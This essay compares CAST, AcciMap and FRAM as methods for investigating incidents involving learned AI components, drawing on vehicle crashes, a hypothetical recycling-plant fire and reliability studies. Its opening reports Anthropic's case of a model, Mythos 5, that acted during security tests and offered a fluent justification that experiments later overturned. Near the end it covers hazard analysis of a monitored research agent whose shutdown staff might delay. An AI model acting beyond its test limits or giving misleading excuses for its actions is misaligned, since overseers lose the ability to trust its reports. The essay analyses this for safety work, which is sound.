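Anthropic's July account is the best argument for calling this a defect of the methods. It reads much like a quick CAST analysis. According to it, the testers told the model that it had no internet access, and the model reasonably treated what it found as simulated. A CAST analyst tries to establish why each action seemed right at the time, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written out such a reason. This approach corrects for hindsight when the witness is human, but it can lead the analyst to accept an excuse from a model that produces fluent justifications. Rerunning the model with different evidence overturned the July account, and none of the three procedures includes that step. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP has to change for systems that learn from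 examples, and they warn that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety.

However, investigators don't expect a control structure to explain why a steel part cracked. They send the part to a laboratory and use the result. At Moerdijk, chemistry explained why the reactor exploded, and CAST helped explain why nobody had repeated the safety tests on the catalyst. Similarly, Anthropic's experiments explain how the model treated evidence, and a systemic analysis explains why nobody had run such experiments before July. The verdict of misalignment does not explain the role of training either. It names a pattern of behaviour, and Anthropic could not find the cause even with full access to its training data.

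This second argument seems right about training, because a method can hardly be defective for lacking an answer nobody has. The objection about excuses is harder to dismiss, but answering it takes a small addition to the procedure, not a new theory. Leveson already writes down the questions that an investigator should have asked. For Mythos 5, one of them would have been whether its actions depended on its stated belief, which Anthropic could have begun testing the day it found the transcript.

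## Which causes inside a learned component each method brings out or hides

Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 with altered evidence because it had trained the model and kept the transcripts. Most investigators have to request access to the model and transcripts from someone else, so it matters what their method leads them to ask for.

To compare the three methods, suppose a recycling plant has a camera above its conveyor belt. A trained model scores each object from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to contain a battery. If the score is above a threshold, a jet of air blows the object off the belt before it reaches the shredder. Two workers farther along pick out anything else that looks dangerous. A disposable vape containing a lithium battery gets past the camera and the workers. The shredder crushes it and a fire starts.

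Six kinds of cause might lie behind the fire:

| Cause | Example at the plant | Place in CAST | Place in AcciMap | Place in FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and target | The photographs are older than disposable vapes; the labels mark only loose batteries | Developers' process model | Management levels, with further causes above | Output of "collect and label photographs" |
| Objective | Training counted a missed battery and a false alarm as equally bad | Model's control algorithm; developers' control action | Technical management | Control on "train the model" |
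| Unfamiliar input | The vape looks like a highlighter pen | Model's process model; missing feedback to developers | Equipment and surroundings | Input to "scan the belt" |
| Threshold and confidence | A manager raised the threshold after too many false alarms | Control algorithm; manager's control action | Technical management | Precision of "scan the belt" |
| Update | A new version is better on average but worse on vapes | Changes over time, in step 4 | A box for the update, without before and after | Two instantiations, one for each version |
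| Reliance | The workers stopped looking for batteries | Workers' process model | People's activities, with staffing decisions above | Coupling from "scan the belt" to "pick by hand" |

Every cell has an entry, so an analyst who already knows the cause can record it with any of the methods, but the methods differ in how likely an analyst is to find the cause by using them.

### Training data, target and objective

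Asking why the developers' choices seemed right at the time leads a CAST analyst to the data, because the developers must have believed that their photographs covered what comes down the belt. But the analyst must first include the developers in the control structure. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. They argue that records of operation are normally enough to explain a conventional system's failures, whereas a learned component's errors may come from data collection, training or the model's design. Leveson's theory has a hierarchy for development, so analysts leave development out by habit, not because the theory excludes it.

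An AcciMap analyst reaches the data by asking what influenced each box, and can repeat the question to find earlier causes. The photographs were old because the supplier had no budget for new ones, and there were vapes in household waste because shops did not have to take them back. CAST and FRAM lead to the shops less directly. FRAM is the weakest of the three at reaching the data because its procedure starts from the activities that everyday work depends on. The plant runs every day without anyone taking photographs, so an analyst may never draw taking them as a function.

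The target, meaning what the labels record, is easier to overlook than the data because everyone involved may be satisfied with it. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers in the hospital case were explicitly concerned about bias and still did not see that using cost as the target concealed it. If an investigator had asked whether they had considered bias, they would truthfully have said yes. A more useful question would be what the label records, and for whom or what that differs from what the user needs. None of the three procedures includes that question, although CAST comes close, since the analyst compares each controller's responsibility with what it did.

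Causes in the training objective are even harder to find. If one object in a thousand contains a battery, and training treats a missed battery and a false alarm as equally bad, a model that never fired the jet would be right 99.9% of the time. Qi and colleagues give a similar example for a car's emergency brake, in which developers leave a secondary goal out of the reward that the model learns from. They record this omission as an unsafe control action by the developers, which a CAST analyst would look for. The analyst may still miss a problem with the objective if the developers kept a default setting and don't remember making a choice.

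### Unfamiliar inputs, thresholds and updates

Leveson holds that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, and that most result from changes in the assumptions behind the design. She proposes using those assumptions as warning signs. One assumption at the plant was that the photographs showed every common kind of battery. Staff could have tested it each month by counting the kinds they found in the waste. A CAST analyst who asks what feedback the developers received would notice that nobody did this count. An AcciMap shows more clearly than CAST why vapes had become common, and a FRAM analyst would expect the contents of the belt to vary.

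An investigator can't tell just by looking at an input whether it was unfamiliar to the model. A vape's resemblance to a pen could plausibly explain why the model missed it, but so could a wet belt. To find out, the investigator needs to run the saved model on pictures of vapes on wet and dry belts, and none of the procedures includes that step.

A threshold is easier to investigate because it is a number somebody chose. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes this choice for filters that screen the prompts and pictures of image generators. Depending on the threshold, a filter lets through too much harmful material or blocks too much legitimate use. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats such safeguards as controllers, which can themselves do harm by suppressing correct answers. FRAM probably gives the best account of why the plant's manager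 raised the threshold. Each false alarm put a harmless object in the battery bin, and sorting the bin took workers away from the belt.

An analyst who finds that the manager raised the threshold may stop there, but should first check the vape's score. If the manager raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 and the vape scored 0.7, the change explains the miss. If the vape scored 0.02, it would have passed at either setting, and reversing the manager's decision would not help.

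Updates, retraining and wider use can outpace existing safeguards. Rismani and colleagues regard this class of cause as unique to AI, but the untested changes to the catalyst at Moerdijk were a cause of the same kind. A model update does differ from most changes to written software, because it can alter the response to every input at once and there are no changed lines to read. CAST analysts look for changes over time in step 4. FRAM analysts can compare the two versions if the plant kept records of both. An AcciMap can include "supplier installed update" but does not show performance before and after it. If the supplier updates the camera remotely and nobody records which version was running, analysts using any of the three methods will probably miss the change.

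### People's reliance on the output

All three methods treat people as part of the system, and they are best at bringing out people's reliance on the component. A CAST analyst would find that the workers believed the camera caught batteries. An AcciMap would show an arrow to that belief from the decision to cut the team from four workers to two when the camera arrived. A FRAM analyst would ask what the workers used to do, and might learn that they had also noticed leaking canisters.

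Rismani and colleagues use the example of a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies to show why it matters how doctors rely on such a system. An audit of the model alone could find its performance acceptable, but a doctor who trusts or misreads an imperfect alert may still misdiagnose a child. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the system effectively controls the doctors, so the control structure differs from the one for optional alerts even when the software is identical.

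An analyst may find reliance too easily because it involves a person, often on video, who can explain what happened, while the model cannot. Kroll and colleagues borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. In one of their examples, a nurse takes the blame for not noticing that a chatbot has recommended a harmful drug. An analysis that explains the nurse's trust thoroughly but barely explains the chatbot's recommendation could also shift the blame to the nurse, even if its author meant to avoid blame.

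### A process model that nobody can read

CAST analysts record a controller's process model separately from its control algorithm because the two need different repairs. In MCAS, the process model needed a comparison of the two sensors, and the control algorithm needed a new rule for when to act again after the pilots made a correction.

A neural network is a long series of calculations using numbers adjusted during training. The same numbers determine both how the network represents its surroundings and how it responds to them, so it has no separate part for each.

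How much this matters depends on which steps of the decision the network performs. At the plant, the network produces a score and a written rule compares it with the threshold. An analyst can treat the score as the process model and the rule as the control algorithm, but this does not explain how the network produced the score. Uber's car similarly had a readable list of objects between the classifier and the brakes.

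Some systems have no readable stage in between. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, studied a simulated drone that learned by trial and error to deliver packages through a forest. Since they could not draw the controls inside the network, they divided the mission into phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing) and looked for hazards in each phase by experiment. For obstacle avoidance, they placed a tree in the drone's way and increased the wind:

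| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that got past the tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues could also describe the drone's error as steering too little or too much. They acknowledge that such tests reveal correlations between conditions and failures, and that they still have a limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions. They concluded that training had included too little wind, and added stages of three million time steps at each wind level. Comparing the drone before and after this extra training would test their explanation, but they have left those results for later work.

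Qi and colleagues instead extended the control structure into the network. Their version, DeepSTPA, has control loops for each stage of development and for the layers of the model. For the emergency brake, they list hazards such as a layer that scans the image too coarsely to extract enough detail, which gives an engineer something specific to check. But the causes they suggest include "The model's generalisation ability is inadequate", which would fit almost any network that made a mistake. In their own comparison, they rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, though DeepSTPA takes more time. The rating shows that a larger diagram has room for more entries, but they did not test whether those entries explain real failures.

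*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* partly gets around the problem by describing AI as a controlled process as well as a controller. As a controller, the plant's camera has a process model that nobody can read. But the supplier and the manager also control the camera, so their process models include it, and an investigator can ask them whether the supplier thought it recognised vapes and whether the manager knew it had never seen one. The answers would explain why the plant relied on the camera, though not why the camera missed the vape. For the camera's own entry, the analyst would do better to record how its output changes with the input than to guess what it "thought" was on the belt.

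### One box and the arrow into it

An AcciMap can be accurate about the training data and still give the wrong explanation of the fire. Suppose an arrow leads from a box reading "no vapes in training photographs" to one reading "camera misses vape". The history behind the first box, involving budgets, suppliers and waste rules, is well documented. The arrow is a claim about how the model learned, and the method does not require the analyst to test it. The camera's resolution may have been too low to tell a vape from a pen, in which case more photographs would not have helped.

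Much of the map's explanation depends on the arrow because the model usually has only one box, or shares one with the rest of the machine, as the classifier did on the Actor Map of the Uber crash. All the upper levels connect to the fire through that box. Thorough documentation of those levels makes the whole map look more convincing, including the part nobody tested.

An analyst can easily improve an AcciMap, within the method's rules, by dividing the model's box into the version that was running, the score it gave, the threshold and the known error rate for that kind of object, and by noting the evidence for each arrow beside it. At the plant, retraining a copy of the model with vapes in the photographs would test the arrow from the data. An analyst who cannot arrange such a test can at least mark the arrow as untested.

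### An error that does not vary

FRAM suits components that are right only most of the time, because its users expect output to vary and do not treat each variation as a fault. This can also hide an error. Suppose that the plant checks a week's waste by hand:

| | On the belt | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batteries | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| Vapes | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

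The camera misses about 5 batteries in 100, which a FRAM analyst could reasonably record as ordinary variability. The analyst might then suggest a second camera to damp it. If the misses were independent, only two or three batteries a week would get past both cameras. But if the second camera runs the same model, it will probably miss most of the same vape batteries.

Hollnagel's usual scheme describes how an output varies in timing and precision. A model that missed every vape would not vary in how it treated vapes, because it would be wrong in the same way each time, as the hospital algorithm was about Black patients. The couplings would help explain why the error reached the shredder, for instance because workers who had watched the jet catch hundreds of batteries no longer checked, but not why the camera missed vapes in particular.

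An analyst can reduce this problem by sorting a function's outputs by kind of input before describing how they vary, and by adding "collect photographs" and "train the model" to the diagram. The lack of vapes in the photographs then becomes an imprecise output that passes from one function to the next. But the analyst must first suspect which kinds of input matter. The fire gave analysts a reason to suspect vapes at the plant, but at the hospital they needed an audit that compared patients by race.

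### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues followed the standard STPA handbook on three systems to learn how much of the method would need to change for AI. The first was the sepsis warning, a simple linear model under development in the Netherlands, for which they relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. The second was a Canadian project in which an insulin pump learns each patient's dose, for which the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. The third was the text-to-image platforms that artists use to draft storyboards, for which they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

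They found that the steps carried over, and identifying unsafe control actions needed hardly any change. Their guideline, PHASE, makes four main adjustments:

- Losses include harms such as loss of privacy or creativity, as well as injury and damage.
- The analyst draws system boundaries around activities such as data collection, development and use. The people they consulted had little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it, so a boundary around the model itself was less useful.
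- A component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.
- The analyst looks for changes in what the model can do and how people use it.

For accident investigators, the most useful result is a way to trace a harm to its source. If the sepsis warning contributed to a wrong diagnosis, the investigator could look for three causes. A gap in the data would appear as missing feedback between the data team and the model's developers, poor training as a flaw in the control algorithm, and a doctor's misunderstanding as a wrong process model. Several of these could act together. This gives the investigator a sensible order of search, but they would still need to experiment on the model to tell a gap in the data from poor training.

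PHASE has not had a strict test. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and students tried out the guideline in a course. Nobody gave analysts a system with a known but undisclosed fault to see whether they would find it using PHASE.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to the most capable AI models. He started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch concerned an AI agent doing research inside the company that built it. Mylius diagrammed the staff, software and monitoring around the agent and worked through how their actions could become unsafe. He found organisational as well as technical causes, including pressure to finish work that might lead staff to delay a shutdown.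 He acknowledges that the sketch was never meant to be complete, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

Mylius also argues that a company with a finished STPA could begin a CAST investigation quickly after an incident, since both methods use the same kind of control structure. This seems right, and it would save time when investigators are under pressure. The preparation need not take much staff time. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

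Mylius's own analysis covers only the period after deployment, so an investigator who reused its diagram would have no boxes for training data, objectives or earlier tests, where several of the six causes lie. A diagram drawn before an incident also records what the company believed at the time. If Anthropic had drawn one before its security tests, it would presumably have shown a sealed environment. An investigator should therefore treat the diagram as evidence of people's assumptions and redraw it from what happened.

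### Systems specified by examples

Kroll and colleagues favour systems thinking, but in *Unsafe at any AUC* they question whether STAMP carries over to AI, mainly because developers often specify AI systems with examples instead of written procedures.

In conventional engineering, an analyst derives requirements for a part from the safety constraints and checks the part against those requirements. The developers of the plant's camera instead gave it labelled photographs, and the labels define the right answer only for those photographs. Two models could give the same label to every photograph and still classify the vape differently. An analyst may therefore be unable to tell whether the camera broke its specification, because the specification does not mention vapes.

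One reply is that the safety constraint applies to the whole system and does not depend on how any part of it learned. No battery may enter the shredder, so the vape violated the constraint regardless of the labels. The plant could also enforce the constraint without changing the model, for example by adding an X-ray scanner or more workers at the belt. Jeffrey Snover takes this view in a blog post written after he attended a STAMP workshop at MIT (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). He argues that talk of "AI safety" wrongly treats the technology as a system when it is a component of one.

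This is a good reply for the plant. It is weaker for the drone, where one network does most of the controlling, and weaker still where nobody can state the constraint precisely. Rismani and colleagues list "loss of creativity" among the losses for image platforms, but it is hard to say what measurement would show that a platform had violated a constraint on that. Kroll and colleagues worry that translating social harms into engineering language may narrow them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves alignment outside its framework.

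Investigators can also run experiments. They can rerun a saved model a hundred times with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a nurse's decision. In this respect a learned component is easier to study than a person. But experiments cannot provide a complete list of inputs to try. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their tests may miss rare cases, and the plant would have tested vapes only if someone had thought of them.

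On balance, the objection does not show that STAMP fails for AI. A CAST analyst can still examine the constraints, feedback and decisions around a learned component in the usual way, including the choice of examples. But the analyst can no longer assume that a specification defines what the component should have done.

An analysis is valid only within the boundary that the analyst drew, and Kroll and colleagues also warn that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is safe. The drone study shows how easily this can happen. Its safety constraint required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and the drone broke that constraint in still air with a single tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, because it did not hit the tree in still air and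 rarely failed in light wind.

The problem is older than AI. Leveson recounts that after a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that its safety assessment had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on finding what was unsafe about it. Mylius draws on the same review to argue that an STPA should stay focused on action. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson on the related complaint that extra controls only make a system more complicated. She holds that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. For a learned component, that means repeating the checks whenever the component, its inputs or its users change.

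## How far the findings depend on the analyst and the available record

Each analysis described so far was the work of a single team, and another team might have reached different results. Stanton and colleagues conceded in 2019 that information about reliability and validity was "scant, if any" for most of the methods they ranked. They rated AcciMap "medium" for evidence of both, and listed CAST and FRAM only as "N/A". The *RCIP Feasibility Study* records that the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, nevertheless chose AcciMap for a trial of road collision investigation on the basis of that review. Researchers have since tested AcciMap and CAST more thoroughly, but not FRAM.

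### Thirty analysts and one crash

The largest test, reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), used the Uber crash. Thirty people with safety-related jobs learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet at a one-day workshop. They spent an hour applying each method to the crash and repeated the analyses four weeks later. Most were new to the methods, and only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high.

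The researchers supplied the contributory factors, so the participants did not have to find any causes. For AcciMap, the participants placed 37 factors on eight levels and connected them with arrows. For CAST, they received a finished control structure and 17 factors, and decided which control or feedback link each factor belonged to and what type of failure it was.

The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when two analyses match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They regarded 0.8 as strong and 0.5 as moderate.

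| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (30 people, mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Different people (10 people, median) | 0.31 | 0.49 |

AcciMap was less reliable for drawing arrows than for placing factors. On average, only 36% of the arrows in a person's second map had also been in the first, compared with 76% for the placing of factors. Between two different people, the typical figures were 27% and 57%. This is a serious weakness because the arrows represent the causal claims. The recommendations will hardly change if one analyst puts the decision to switch off City Safety under engineers and another puts it under company management. But the chain from missing standards to the late intervention consisted of arrows, and another analyst with the same boxes might not have drawn it.

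CAST's lead over AcciMap is harder to interpret because the CAST task was more constrained. An AcciMap with 37 boxes has hundreds of possible arrows, whereas the CAST participants matched 17 factors to 14 links already drawn for them. They did not draw the control structure or work out what each controller believed, which is most of what a CAST analyst does. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own structures. It would probably be lower still for systems with learned components. In the hospital case, for example, one analyst could reasonably attribute the false belief about patients to the algorithm, and another to the engineers who chose its target.

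When participants classified failures in CAST, they typically agreed with each other on 56% of them but with their own earlier answers on only 43%. The 56% figure comes from ten participants with at least five years' experience, after their second round of training, so practice may well help.

A smaller test was closer to real work because the analysts had to find the causes themselves. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two based on STAMP and two using AcciMap. The causes overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP analyses and by 38% between the two AcciMaps. Both tests therefore favour CAST, but with only two analyses per method in the smaller one, the difference could also be due to the analysts.

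*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams drew AcciMaps and found 15, 21 and 31 links. The teams agreed more on factors close to the event than on organisational ones. This is a problem for AcciMap because its coverage of the upper levels is the main reason to choose it.

AcciMap findings probably vary between analysts partly because analysts do not all follow the same procedure. Branford wrote guidelines for drawing AcciMaps and tested them by having several people analyse one accident independently. But researchers who later used AcciMap on a British train derailment did not use her procedure because it differed too much from Rasmussen's original format.

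FRAM has even less of a common procedure. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) reviewed five of their own uses of the method in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* and concluded that it is hard to speak of "the" FRAM. They distinguish a "computational" FRAM, which treats the model as a description of a real system, from a "reflexive" one, which explores how people experience their work. They also find the last of the four steps underspecified, because the handbook gives little instruction beyond monitoring and controlling variability. When staff on a ward use FRAM to discuss their own work, two teams can both learn something even if they draw different diagrams. Accident investigators need more agreement, because the hospital has to decide which explanation to act on.

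### Whether the causes are the real ones

Analysts can agree on findings that are wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested validity by comparing participants' AcciMap and CAST analyses with an expert analysis. The methods showed similar, moderate validity, which Hulme and colleagues did not consider satisfactory.

The test is also limited because experts make mistakes. For example, Stanton and colleagues' map of the Uber crash omitted SAE's guidelines on road testing. If the researchers had used that map as the benchmark, a participant who made the same mistake would have scored a point for it.

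Filho and colleagues instead measured validity by how much the causes found with the two methods overlapped. The overlap was as low as 8%. Each method may have found real causes that the other missed, so the low overlap does not show that either was wrong. But it suggests that the choice of method can affect the findings more than the choice of analyst.

An investigator can sometimes check whether a learned component caused an incident by rerunning it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Nobody can rerun a government's decision to allow road tests, so this check works only for causes at the lowest level of an AcciMap or control structure. But the three methods give the least help at that level.

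### A gorge walk and a derailment

Researchers have also compared the methods on accidents without AI. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) applied AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS to the deaths of six students and their teacher, who drowned on a guided walk in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The three outputs differed significantly. Salmon and colleagues recommended using AcciMap with a list of failure types for the industry concerned, which would give it some of the structure of HFACS's fixed categories. Such a list should help analysts describe factors in the same words, but they would still have to decide where to draw the arrows between those factors.

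The second comparison concerned a train that derailed at Grayrigg, in north-west England, on 23 February 2007, killing one passenger. The bars that held the movable rails in position at a set of points had failed. Five days earlier, a manager had forgotten an inspection that should have revealed the damage. Two human factors researchers analysed the derailment using AcciMap, CAST and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's model, which is based on Reason's Swiss cheese model.

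All three analyses covered the missed inspection and the weak management of maintenance behind it. They differed mainly in what they showed about these causes:

- **The Australian model** gave the clearest account of events and conditions at the track, including the step-by-step failure of the bars.
- **AcciMap** showed more of the context of managers' decisions, such as rules on access to the track that left little time for inspections.
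- **CAST** was the only one to set out who was responsible for which safety constraint and what feedback each of them had. It also took about twice as long as either of the others.

The researchers rated AcciMap's reliability as low and CAST's as moderate, mainly because CAST came with more guidance. The later tests support that judgement.

Neither the AcciMap nor the CAST analysis was complete, because the official report, the only source for both, lacked some of the necessary information. The AcciMap's row for national government stayed empty, and the CAST analyst could not tell whether changes since 2002, when a new company took over the tracks, had gradually made the railway less safe. A specialist investigation branch wrote that report, which was detailed, and few analysts of AI incidents will have a source as good.

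### How safety experts choose a method

Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) interviewed 11 safety experts and held focus groups with another 18 for *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*. The researchers among them preferred thorough systemic methods, while practitioners wanted a quick method. Managers often asked practitioners for numerical probabilities of human error, although seven of the experts doubted such figures.

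Experts who had used AcciMap liked it for showing the big picture but found it less detailed than FRAM on interactions. They considered STAMP thorough but difficult, and better suited to researchers. Users of HFACS, a stricter method, complained that it forced them to tick boxes, and one expert warned that with overly directive guidance "the tool is using you". The lists that might make AcciMap more reliable could have the same effect on an analyst who meets an unlisted kind of failure, which is likely with AI.

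The focus groups tried out FRAM's central idea on a routine railway task, closing a stretch of line so that staff can work on it. They looked for ways in which variation in one step could affect a much later one. For instance, a signaller might close the wrong stretch because someone requested the wrong location or because the signaller confirmed the details incorrectly. Of the 13 people who already knew FRAM, 10 found complex combinations of this kind, but only 2 of the 5 newcomers did. Even experienced users were unsure how to apply the method, and some newcomers did not know how far to take the analysis. FRAM has no rule for when to stop, so two analysts may reach different findings because one spent longer on the analysis.

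About half of the 29 experts worked for one European rail agency, and the study did not cover AI. Their complaints about time would still apply to a technology company under pressure to publish an explanation.

A language model could save some of the analyst's time. In a 2025 trial, Fowler and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 draft a CAST analysis and an AcciMap of the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390. The model first left out air traffic control, then placed it under the aircraft's crew. It also gave a wrong part number and drew poor diagrams, especially for the AcciMap. ChatGPT 3.5 was far behind the best models even then, so these errors are a poor guide to what current models can do. The trial also could not show whether a model would find causes that investigators had missed, because the official report had long been public.

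### What Cruise's investigators published

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned two investigations and published the reports in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data and found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was. One of the car's cameras had shown the woman's legs the whole time. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Staff had shown officials a video of the crash and largely relied on it to reveal the dragging, without making sure the officials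 saw or understood that part.

Recommendations on safety engineering were outside the reports' scope. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to fill that gap in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), drawing lessons by combining facts from different parts of the two reports. Among other things, he criticised the software's inaccurate picture of the scene after the collision, the decision to let the car move again so readily, and the company's disorganised response. In a CAST analysis, these would fit well as a flaw in the car's process model, a flaw in its control algorithm and poor coordination among controllers.

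Koopman's paper shows that an outsider can do useful work with good published evidence. But Cruise had decided what its investigators would look into, and Koopman could not ask them to investigate further. The NTSB sets its own scope and can compel a company to hand over evidence. In the Uber case it went beyond the car's logs to examine how Uber supervised its operators, which a company commissioning an inquiry into its own crash may not ask for.

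### Working from press reports

An analyst who starts from the press reports in the AI Incident Database usually has much less information than Koopman had. In the first few days, journalists often depend on what the company tells them. After the Cruise crash, reporters saw a video that ended before the taxi dragged the woman. The dragging became widely known only on 24 October, when California suspended Cruise's permits. An analyst who drew an AcciMap from the early coverage would have explained the first impact, which another driver had set in motion, but missed the dragging, which was the part of the accident most clearly caused by the software.

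Even accurate reports tend to leave out what an analyst needs to know about a learned component. In the imagined fire at the recycling plant, a newspaper would report the damage and perhaps the vape. It would probably not give the camera's score for the vape, the threshold, the model version or the contents of the training photographs, and without these the analyst could not tell which of the six possible causes was responsible. For the hospital algorithm, Walsh and Schulker had a published audit to work from.

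Press coverage also affects which incidents enter the database. The press reports deaths on public roads but seldom near misses in warehouses, and a patient passed over by an algorithm may not know it happened. An analyst can use the database to find cases and to see that a kind of failure has occurred more than once, but not to estimate how often it occurs. The database can supply much of the information for the first step of a CAST analysis, but the later steps need evidence from inside the company.

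### What each method loses

When a company withholds evidence about a learned component, the three methods suffer differently:

| Missing evidence | CAST | AcciMap | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the incident | No process model for the component, and no timing of its actions | Lower arrows become guesses | No record of what varied that day |
| Training data | No check on what the developers assumed | Fewer boxes for management; upper rows unaffected | Little change, unless training is one of the functions |
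| Test results | Unclear what developers and managers knew | Unclear whether approval was reasonable | Ordinary error rate unknown |
| Records of normal operation | Feedback and gradual change hard to assess | Little change | No basis for describing everyday variation |

Gaps in the record affect FRAM most, because its users need to know how the component and the people around it behave on ordinary days, and a company is even less likely to publish that than the log of a crash. An analyst in a hospital can get some of this information by talking to staff, as the infusion researchers did, but an outsider studying an AI company normally cannot. The FRAM analysis of the Uber crash had the same difficulty.

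CAST also loses a great deal, particularly if the logs are missing, because the analyst cannot reconstruct what the component registered before it acted. But the loss is visible because the method requires an explanation of every controller's behaviour. Where an explanation is missing, analysts who follow Leveson's practice write down the unanswered question, and a regulator or a court could then request the information.

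Of the three methods, AcciMap loses least when the analyst has only public records, because laws, permits and public statements are available to anyone. An outsider can fill the upper half of the map within days and put a single box labelled "software error" near the bottom. The map may then make governments and managers look most important only because the analyst had more documents about them. The analyst can reduce this risk by adding boxes for missing evidence, such as "test results: not released".
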